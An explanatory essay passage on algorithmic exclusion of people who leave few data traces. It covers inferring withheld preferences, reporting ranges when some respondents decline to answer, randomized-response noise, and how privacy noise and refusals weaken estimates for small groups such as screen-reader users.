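Jonas Lerman's essay *Big Data and Its Exclusions* (2013) was among the first works on people whom data collection misses. It compares a professional in Manhattan, whose phone, cards and social media record her all day, with a restaurant worker in Camden, New Jersey, who is paid in cash and leaves few digital traces. Lerman warned that as governments and companies come to rely on such data, the restaurant worker could suffer "a new kind of voicelessness", because institutions would plan around the preferences they can observe. Catherine Tucker later called this harm algorithmic exclusion.

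Lerman proposed a legal principle that would bar the state, when it allocates public goods and services, from treating people worse because they leave few records. The state could meet that duty without tracking anybody, by consulting people in person or by keeping a service available to everyone. The principle would protect both people who deliberately withhold information and those who have no chance to provide it, and officials would not have to tell the two groups apart.

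A chatbot would not be obliged to know Rosa's tastes if she has refused to reveal them. Someone who keeps her preferences private can reasonably expect ordinary service and a fair share of any protection that applies to everyone, but not an accurate personal profile. She does have a claim against developers who guess. If Rosa declines to state her religion and a company infers it from her friends' answers, the company has defeated the purpose of her refusal, whether or not the guess is right.

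Estimating a group's views intrudes much less than estimating one person's, and an organiser can often avoid even that. Suppose 1,000 people receive a question, 480 say yes, 320 say no and 200 decline to answer. Support is 60% among those who answered, but among all 1,000 it could be anything from 48% to 68%, depending on what the 200 think. Publishing that range counts the people who declined without attributing an opinion to any of them. The result is less definite, however, and here the organiser could not say whether most people are in favour.

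Withholding answers also affects other people. If ten of 20 screen-reader users withhold theirs, the margin of error for the group rises from 22 points to 31, and the ten who answered become easier to overlook. In a group of 1,000, ten refusals would make almost no difference. Members of small groups therefore face more pressure to give up their privacy, even though they are usually easier to identify from their answers.

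Adding random noise is a compromise. In one version, each person secretly flips a coin before answering yes or no. On heads she tells the truth. On tails she flips again and says yes for heads or no for tails. Nobody can be sure what any one person thinks, because a quarter of those whose true answer is no will say yes. But the organiser knows the odds and can still estimate the total. If 55% say yes, true support is about 60%.

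Statistical agencies can protect privacy by adding noise to the figures they publish, as the Census Bureau has done. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has banned the bureau from doing this, and that the bureau may publish fewer statistics as a result. If agencies withhold figures instead, small groups will probably lose the most data, since figures about a few people are the easiest to trace to individuals.

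Noise added to protect people's answers is also a bigger problem for small groups. The coin method doubles the margin of error when opinion is evenly split. For 1,000 raters, the margin rises from about 3 percentage points to 6, which a developer can usually tolerate. For the 20 screen-reader users, it rises from 22 points to 44, which leaves their views almost unknown. A developer using this method would need answers from 80 screen-reader users to learn as much as from 20 unprotected answers.
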